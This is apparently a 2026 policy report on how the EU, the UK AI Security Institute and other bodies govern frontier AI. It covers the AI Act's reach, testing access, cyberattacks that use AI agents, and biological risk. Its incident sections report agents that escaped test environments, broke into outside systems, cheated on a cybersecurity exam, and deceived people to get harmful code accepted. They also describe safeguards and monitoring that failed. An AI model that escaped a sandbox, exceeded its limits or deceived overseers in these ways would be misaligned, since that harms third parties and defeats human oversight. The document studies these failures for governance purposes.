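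Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a narrower theory from a Commission official in the Euronews article. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU.

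Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, in which the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would then be in how the company prepared for the test, whether or not the agent reached Europe. The Act and the Commission's guidance give this theory some support. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission defines as starting with the first large pre-training run. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also says that a developer's duties begin when pre-training starts.

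Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better, but it is hard to reconcile with duties that begin during training. They could be reconciled if a company has no duties for a model it never releases but, once it releases one, must be able to show that it assessed the risks from the start. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to describe a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, not an unintended escape.

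A related problem is that the Act may not cover models a company uses only internally. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, points out that the Act's opening clause covers AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A company could argue that a model it never sells is outside the Act. The Commission's FAQ partly addresses this by counting certain internal uses as placing on the market. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

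The outcome matters for loss of control, which could begin before a company releases anything. Scannell's reading gives the EU no power under the Act before release, and the official's gives it power only after an agent has escaped and affected the European market. Under either reading, the Commission could not act if an agent harmed only people in Brazil, or if its developer stopped it at the last moment. Only the broader theory would let the Commission act on careless testing before anyone was harmed.

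Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But when the Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts met her that month, its members warned that leading companies' security and safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported.

### Whether the safeguards spread worldwide

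A safeguard that applies only to European accounts would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, because an attacker could open an account elsewhere. The Act's value for the hard problems therefore depends largely on the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because they find it cheaper than following them only in Europe.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this will happen with AI. Christoph (2026) contrasts the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data, and then had no reason to maintain weaker systems for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and others whatever their own law requires.

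Iradukunda (2025), by contrast, argues that signatories will treat the Code of Practice as their worldwide standard, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may require changing the model itself, provided that the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence development. The remaining question is which measures a company can separate by market. Suppose that applying a European measure to customers elsewhere costs a company c, including any lost sales, and keeping a second version without the measure costs d. The company will apply the measure everywhere if d is greater than c. The table applies this reasoning to some typical measures.

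| Measure | What a second version would require | Probable reach |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a risk report for regulators | Leaving out some pages | Europe only |
| Blocking dangerous requests on the developer's servers | Switching a filter off by region | Uncertain |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Training another model | Worldwide |
| Testing a model before release | Nothing, because the results describe the same model everywhere | Worldwide |
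| Guarding the model's weights against theft | Keeping a less secure copy, with little benefit | Worldwide |

Christoph is right about reports, but Iradukunda has the better argument about the measures that matter most for catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The Act may therefore be more useful for the hard problems than for disclosure. But there are costs besides d and c. If a measure costs more than a company earns in Europe, the company can launch the model there late or not at all, and the measure will then protect nobody.

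This is also why the Brussels effect is probably weaker for Chinese open-weight developers. A company that gives its model away earns little directly from European downloads, so it has less to lose from being shut out of the market. If it has no offices or assets in Europe, the Commission may also find it hard to collect a fine. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, even if the developer followed every European rule.

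### Leicht's objection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that market rules can in principle influence AI development, since a company may have to change how it trains a model in order to sell it in an important market. Leicht objects on political grounds that the American government will not let other countries decide how its companies build AI, and that the companies know this. When a European requirement becomes too burdensome, a developer can ask Washington for help and use its own economic weight. European governments will give way because they fear retaliation.

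In Leicht's account, the GDPR succeeded because technical officials negotiated it out of public view. By the time politicians in other countries took an interest, companies had already built compliance systems. Each later attempt meets opposition sooner, and governments now regard AI as a strategic matter. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage the Europeans to keep regulating American AI companies.

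He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European, and middle powers spend influence they could use for their own interests. He has similar doubts about coalitions of middle powers. He would rather see safety advocates help these countries defend themselves against misuse and cope with AI's economic effects.

His criticism of the AI Act is qualified. He calls the safety chapter of the Code "a very effective implementation tool", and mainly doubts that the EU could enforce it if it became costly. He also questions whether, given the effort that went into it, it brings much more transparency than SB 53.

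Some events since the Code appeared count against Leicht's argument. The US administration accused the Commission in August 2025 of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported, but most of the leading ones signed. Leicht points to repeated delays in enforcing the Act, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and the AI Office used them within the month. The duties still to come include fundamental-rights assessments for certain high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 and have little to do with frontier development.

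None of this refutes his main prediction, which is about requirements that become burdensome. Answering a request for information takes a developer's lawyers some time. The Commission has not yet ordered a company to withdraw a model or change how it tests one. European officials also have reason to worry about retaliation. Since the June export-control directive to Anthropic, they know that the US government can interrupt access to AI as well as impose tariffs.

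The politics may be less hostile to European enforcement than Leicht expects. He assumes that public attention makes foreign rules harder to impose, but it can also turn people against the companies. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that the Financial Times reported and Uuk summarises. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. If American officials are investigating the same conduct, the White House will find it harder to call a European investigation an attack on American industry, although it could still insist that Americans handle the matter.

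Even if Leicht is right about Washington, his argument limits what the EU can demand but doesn't rule out every demand. A developer will ask its government to intervene only if complying would be worse for it than a political fight. Reporting incidents, giving evaluators access and isolating a test environment properly are all fairly cheap for a company of OpenAI's size, and all bear on loss of control. The company would have much more reason to fight a demand to delay a leading model by six months. The EU is therefore likely to have more power to correct a company's carelessness than to make it give up its lead for the sake of safety.

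### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The EU is unusual in going this far. To find out what other governments without frontier developers have done, Schwab and colleagues examined the primary legal and policy texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They started from the premise that nobody could test Leicht's scepticism against the published record. Existing inventories, such as the OECD's, list a country's laws and strategies, but often not what these texts require, of whom, or with what legal force.

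They therefore split each text into provisions and sorted these into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a jurisdiction had no provision in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Experts helped check the results for individual jurisdictions. Coverage appears broad, with sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions having provisions in at least three areas and eleven in all four.

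Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies, proposals and similar texts, which a developer can ignore without breaking the law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

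The 22% figure counts every provision equally, so a minor reporting rule weighs as much as a power to withdraw a model. It also does not measure enforcement. The finding about evaluation duties is more informative because it does not depend on how the researchers divided the texts into provisions.

Binding duties fall mostly on companies that buy, deploy or distribute AI. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and many duties reach only the businesses those bodies already supervised. A financial regulator, for instance, can tell a bank how to use a chatbot but has no authority over the company that trained it. Prohibitions target what a person or company does with AI nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do. Under a prohibition on use, officials can act only after someone has misused the system,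 which is too late if the misuse is a biological attack.

Incident reporting has similar weaknesses, including in countries with frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine several related incidents that are each too small to report. An agent's failed attempt to escape from a test is a near miss, and probably the most useful warning of loss of control that a regulator could get.

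Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can close some of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. A country could make its evaluation guidance binding, for example, or require developers to report incidents directly. Such rules would give Leicht's critics more examples to cite, but a country with a small market would have much less leverage than the EU because a developer would lose little by leaving.

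Most of these governments have instead set up bodies to evaluate what frontier models can do, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on what it finds. If one discovers that a model can help someone build a weapon, it has to rely on the developer to fix the problem or on another authority to intervene.

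## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest example of a government body examining frontier models built abroad. It has tested leading American models before release, with some safeguards switched off, but it has no legal power over the companies that make them.

### What the institute can see

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's science and technology ministry, founded in 2023. It says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, assessing their abilities in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. At first, evaluators mostly examined models already available to the public. AISI called the move to testing before release a "step change", but it still tests released models to see how they behave in practice and to provide a baseline for new ones.

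AISI can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, which is the most valuable part of its access. If a filter stops a request, the tester does not learn whether the model could have fulfilled it. AISI needs to find this out before an attacker does by getting around the filter.

All this depends on the companies' consent. When AISI finds a weakness, it tells the developer, and the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says this work has strengthened safeguards in areas such as cyber tasks. These fixes can also protect people outside Britain. But the UK government both published the factsheet and funds AISI, and the American testing centre CAISI also examines models before release, so it is hard to tell which fixes would not have happened without AISI. If a developer ignored a warning, AISI could publish its results or alert British security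 agencies, but it could not delay the release.

A developer can also decline to be tested. On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released its model Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

### How Washington interrupted the testing

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's reason as "because they're American companies". *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that President Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, and that the companies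 did not object.

Kommersant attributes the lack of a test of Mythos 5.1 to this request. The dates make that doubtful, since Anthropic had released the model at least two weeks before the press learned of the request. Either the White House had approached the company earlier or Anthropic had its own reasons. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) had described a second refusal within a month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

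The White House soon changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the testing would continue, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

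Leicht expected Washington to step in once foreign requirements became burdensome. AISI imposes no requirements, but the White House still objected, which suggests that even voluntary cooperation that places little burden on companies is less secure than he assumed. However, the hold lasted only a few weeks. The episode shows that AISI's access depends on Washington's tolerance as well as the companies' consent, and that Washington can withdraw its tolerance with a request.

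### The incidents of July 2026

None of the three organisations that reported unsanctioned actions that summer had told its agents to take them.

The first case was in mid-July, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded from this that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during safety testing.

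Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that they occurred in tests with outside partners, whose test environments were misconfigured. Two of the affected companies had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic warned them.

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI published its account in August. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted nineteen such actions. The report's figures give this breakdown by model.

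| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people to get it accepted. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

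Most of the nineteen actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and the table does not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of all runs. Some tasks were also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its limits. This is only a partial explanation, because in some runs an agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and exceeded its limits anyway. AISI does not know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

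AISI had some warning. In July it reported that in an earlier test, which was also impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model trying to cheat had set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's systems. The institute admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

This weakens the case for outside testing a little. Testers need models with their safeguards off, and each additional institute that receives them adds a place where something can go wrong. Anthropic's three incidents, which also arose in tests with outside partners, are further evidence of this risk. Yet AISI's disclosure gave the public detailed evidence about two American companies' models from a body that neither company controls. Any developer, including one in China, can use the published lessons, so this work resembles the best-effort goods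 described above.

### Who had the power to stop the work

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every test run within an hour, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI could stop its own tests, but it could not have stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from running the same models in their own laboratories.

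The only pauses at OpenAI were ones the company made itself. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It now expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert about it within 30 minutes.

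A month later the new arrangements failed in part. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

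OpenAI first stopped only that run. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, because its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause, which OpenAI counts from 20 September, ended on 1 October.

A leading developer held back alone twice in one summer without an order from any government, which counts against the view that nobody in a race will do so. In August the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring added about a fifth to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that Anthropic also made sacrifices, moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and pausing non-essential training.

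Still, the September pause lasted only eleven days, about an eighth of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, so OpenAI kept its income. Eleven days can be enough to repair a fault in a test environment, but a pause that short hardly tests whether a company would give up its lead. OpenAI was also under pressure at home. It announced the wider halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and lawmakers were already calling for a slowdown, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

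OpenAI has since made pausing part of its routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model has no live internet access during research, and that teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the test environment. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, and the output also stops if that system fails. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

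These rules directly address the failure of 20 September, but they rely heavily on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible.

In September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. At present OpenAI both writes this requirement and judges whether it has met it, and nobody outside the company has to approve a decision to continue. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November the company let in four private organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from the inside. The arrangement includes procedures for disputes and for publishing results,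 which may make it harder to ignore unfavourable findings. But none of the four is a government body, and they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

Several governments had some claim to intervene. The US government had the power to do so, as its June directive to Anthropic showed, but in September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, and asked the court to order safeguards, EconoTimes reports. The European Commission, as described above, was still asking questions. Australia had the least control. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and according to TechSpot the authorities heard of it only in September.

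AISI knew more about these models than any other outside body, but it had no authority over their developers. The US government had the most authority and did not want to use it. Better tests by AISI would not change that. British legislation might give AISI a right to information about models sold in Britain, but Britain would still need American cooperation to stop a training run in California.

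### The International Network

AISI also coordinates a group of similar bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

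The Network develops shared methods and has no power to inspect anyone. For its first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had already released. They measured its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages, all far from the hard problems of oversight. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable.

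Governments can't agree on whether a model is dangerous unless their test results are comparable. If one institute lets a model try a task once and another lets it try fifty times with better tools, the first may call the model harmless and the second may call it dangerous. Shared methods also help a country like Kenya, which could not afford to develop them alone. They do not oblige anyone to hand over a model. Canada's institute also argues that evaluators should withhold details about biological, chemical and cyber risks. That is sensible, since a published test can help an attacker, but it means that members may share less about the most important capabilities than about others.

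France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and for whom. For most members, it will inform decisions about their own hospitals, banks and ministries. They can use a test result to prepare for a dangerous model, but not to prevent its release.

The United States plays a considerable role in the Network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Seoul guidance builds on a publication by NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. NIST (2026) also states that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The Network is therefore evidence of what governments can do without China, but not of what they can do without the United States.

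### Testing Chinese models from outside

Although China is absent, any institute can test many Chinese models without asking permission, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and other companies publish the weights for download. CAISI tested DeepSeek models this way and published its findings in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

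The result supports the concern that misuse will shift to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. But it is more than a year old, and it comes from an agency with a declared duty to promote American interests, which gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss it. Beijing might find a similar result from Singapore or Kenya harder to dismiss.

A more basic limit of such tests is that they begin after the weights are public. AISI's early access lets an American developer fix a weakness before anyone can exploit it, but an evaluator who downloads a model can only tell others about weaknesses in a model that is already public. Evaluators also can't use downloads to learn about models that a Chinese company is still training or using internally, and the incidents of 2026 came to light mainly during training and internal use. The companies that disclosed those incidents were American. This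 may mean only that they looked harder, or that American law and public pressure gave them more reason to report what they found.

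## The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In the summer's tests, AI agents attacked outsiders without being told to. By the autumn, criminals and state-backed hackers were deliberately using agents against companies and governments around the world. The damage, mostly stolen data and interrupted services, fell far short of catastrophe. But the attackers could choose from the same models as someone planning a catastrophe, so their attacks help test the claim that misuse shifts to the least guarded model that is capable enough.

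### What the agencies reported

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that guide an AI model through the stages of an attack. Security professionals originally used such programs to test defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers these attacks faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than attacks by people without these tools. Some victims had outages and others had intruders inside their systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

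The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report a personal data breach to the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the regulator's preliminary figures, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the September figure.

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
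|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reports in early October was about five times September's. The true number is probably higher, because the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies. But a single attack on a cloud provider can lead several of its customers to file reports, so attacks may have risen less sharply than reports did. The figures also do not show how many attackers used AI, and *Double Trouble* mentions only a general belief that many did.

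The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because the Trump administration requires the term, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

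Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar warnings within about a week, according to Otto (2026) in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*. Otto also links breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, an American examinations body, to AI hacking frameworks.

### Where the attackers got their models

The NCSC points to two sources, "cheap, capable open models" and "illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other software uses a closed model, and an illegal reseller sells this access without the developer's permission. The developer may not know who the reseller's customers are, but it can close the reseller's account, and the police can pursue the reseller. American companies and authorities could do much about illegal reselling by themselves, at least for American models.

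They have no such power over a model on an attacker's own computer. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Johnson reports that, with a good framework, even easily available models such as those of China's DeepSeek can become powerful hacking tools. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," Loui said.

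The best closed models are several months ahead of open-weight ones, but this lead protects people only from attacks that need the newest abilities. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited this autumn were new. If an older model is good enough to find them, a refusal from the latest American model delays an attacker little longer than it takes to download a different one.

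This supports the view that misuse is close to a weakest-link problem. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that both governments must take part. If China had agreed in October to stop its companies from publishing dangerous models, the copies that people had already downloaded would have kept working, and so would the attacks that relied on them. To prevent those attacks, China would have had to act before its companies released the older models. An agreement now could only affect which models attackers will have in future.

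ARTEX, the framework that the agencies mention most, illustrates how little a late withdrawal can achieve. Its developer released it as open-source software in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer took it down on 8 October, but copies and modified versions continued to spread, according to an FBI alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these panels belong to researchers, and there might have been more without the withdrawal. A developer who regrets publishing an AI model's weights faces the same problem, although ARTEX is not itself a model.

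### What Moonshot held back

A developer that wants to limit the misuse of an open-weight model therefore has to act before it publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

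The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. One probable reason it did not give up more is that hacking skill overlaps with ordinary programming skill, which a company does not want to remove from a model it promotes for coding.

The scores may overstate the practical effect, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt at a task had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may lack the knowledge for some tasks altogether. The removal helps most with those tasks.

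Removing material is also harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. People who download a model can train away its refusals fairly easily, but they need suitable data and more skill to restore missing knowledge. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account of the process frank and unusual for a model launch, but warned that outsiders could not check the company's figures until it released the weights, which it has since done.

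As public fear of AI-powered hacking grew, Moonshot gave up some performance to make its best model less dangerous, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, and its decision counts against the idea that a Chinese developer will show restraint only if a treaty requires it.

However, Moonshot decided for itself how much to remove and whether 81% was low enough. It can decide differently about its next model, and Alibaba and DeepSeek do not have to follow its example. The removal also does not affect the older models that attackers already have. It mainly helps against future attacks that need more ability than those models offer, and only until another company publishes a comparable model without similar cuts. Only the Chinese government could require every developer in China to make such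 cuts before release.

### The case for defence

Governments that cannot take dangerous models away from attackers can still try to make the attacks fail, and organisations can install security updates without a treaty. The best evidence for this approach is the NCSC's finding that good security practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Attackers mostly used known weaknesses, and their tools generated so much activity that they were easy to detect.

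Some of this work is a best-effort good, because when a programmer repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the repair benefits. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the project maintaining the core of Linux, an operating system used on much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

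Leicht makes a political case for the same approach. He expects misuse to hit middle powers early and hard, because criminals will see their rich populations as targets and their governments have paid less attention to AI. If the US government became worried about misuse, it might regulate the models. In his view the EU cannot do that, so it would have to pay for defences, which would also benefit others. He wants governments to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous capabilities do, and he sees Europe's rearmament as a good opportunity to fund them.

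Leicht underrates the EU, which has considerable legal power over models on its market. But he is right that once an attacker has downloaded a model, a European government can do little except defend against attacks and enforce the criminal law.

The approach can also apply to biology. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from suppliers, who can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Any government can require these checks of suppliers on its territory, whether or not the United States and China agree about AI. An attacker who has persuaded a model to help would still have to obtain the DNA.

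### Attack and repair at different speeds

The NCSC's finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because many organisations have not followed advice they have known for years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. The finding also covers only the attacks that the agency has seen, which are less likely to include stealthy ones. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

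AI also makes small gaps in following the advice more dangerous. If an organisation has secured 990 of its 1,000 internet-connected systems, a human attacker with time to examine 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten weak ones. An agent that examines all 1,000 will come across all ten. These numbers are invented, but the NCSC similarly warns that an agent can find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

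Money will not easily solve the problem of speed. According to the FBI alert, some intruders gained special privileges on a target's systems less than three hours after choosing it. Organisations often take days or weeks to install a security update, because they first have to check that it will not break anything. Johnson writes that a rush to fix flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused November's technology outages in the United States. The Canadian government has said it may take some public websites offline while it installs updates.

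Automated defence could narrow the gap. The FBI wants organisations to respond with automatic containment, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). This isolates a suspected intruder without waiting for a person to decide. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker loses little if its agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent disconnects the wrong machine.

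Skilled people are scarce among both defenders and attackers. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security companies cannot keep up with demand, though others disagree that there is a general shortage. Meanwhile, many criminals are still learning to run the new tools. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that the next step to watch for is a paid service that runs the tools for customers. Many more people could then carry out such attacks.

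Attackers will also get better models. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, because two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The agency now advises them to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, as Barry estimates, a model of similar ability could be downloadable around mid-2027. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks of autumn 2026, because the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, but it may stop fewer attacks by models that can discover new weaknesses.

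### Biological threats and loss of control

Most victims of a cyberattack can restore their systems and fix the weakness. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer. COVID-19 vaccine development was exceptionally fast, yet regulators first authorised a widely tested vaccine nearly eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

A defence that fails occasionally may be good enough against hackers but not against pandemics. If it stops 99% of 1,000 attacks, ten succeed. Japanese companies reported about 50 data breaches every day in early October, and the country kept functioning. But a single successful release of an engineered pathogen could kill people in every country.

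A customer turned away by a DNA supplier that screens orders can look for one with lower standards, so even a country with strict rules depends on how suppliers elsewhere screen their orders. Some of those suppliers are outside both the United States and China, so a deal between the two would not be enough. Screening also catches known pathogens better than new ones. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production do not depend on recognising the attacker or the pathogen in advance. They also help against natural outbreaks, so a government has reason to pay for them even if it doubts that AI will ever help anyone make a weapon.

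Good security can also help a little with loss of control. In the summer, models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, so ordinary precautions would probably have kept many of them out. Better monitoring by potential victims could also give developers an early warning.

But such precautions work only against agents that ordinary defences can stop. They do not correct the system that escaped or let the victim end the training run that produced it. A country that relies on its own defences has no say in whether a company in California or Beijing builds a system that can overcome them.

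## International bodies that proceed without one or both states

Governments that want a say in how companies build frontier models have mostly sought it together, through panels, summits and declarations. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries had joined none of the main international AI initiatives and that only seven, all developed countries, had joined every one, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025). Nobody is in charge of all these initiatives, and some scholars see advantages in that.

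### The case for many overlapping bodies

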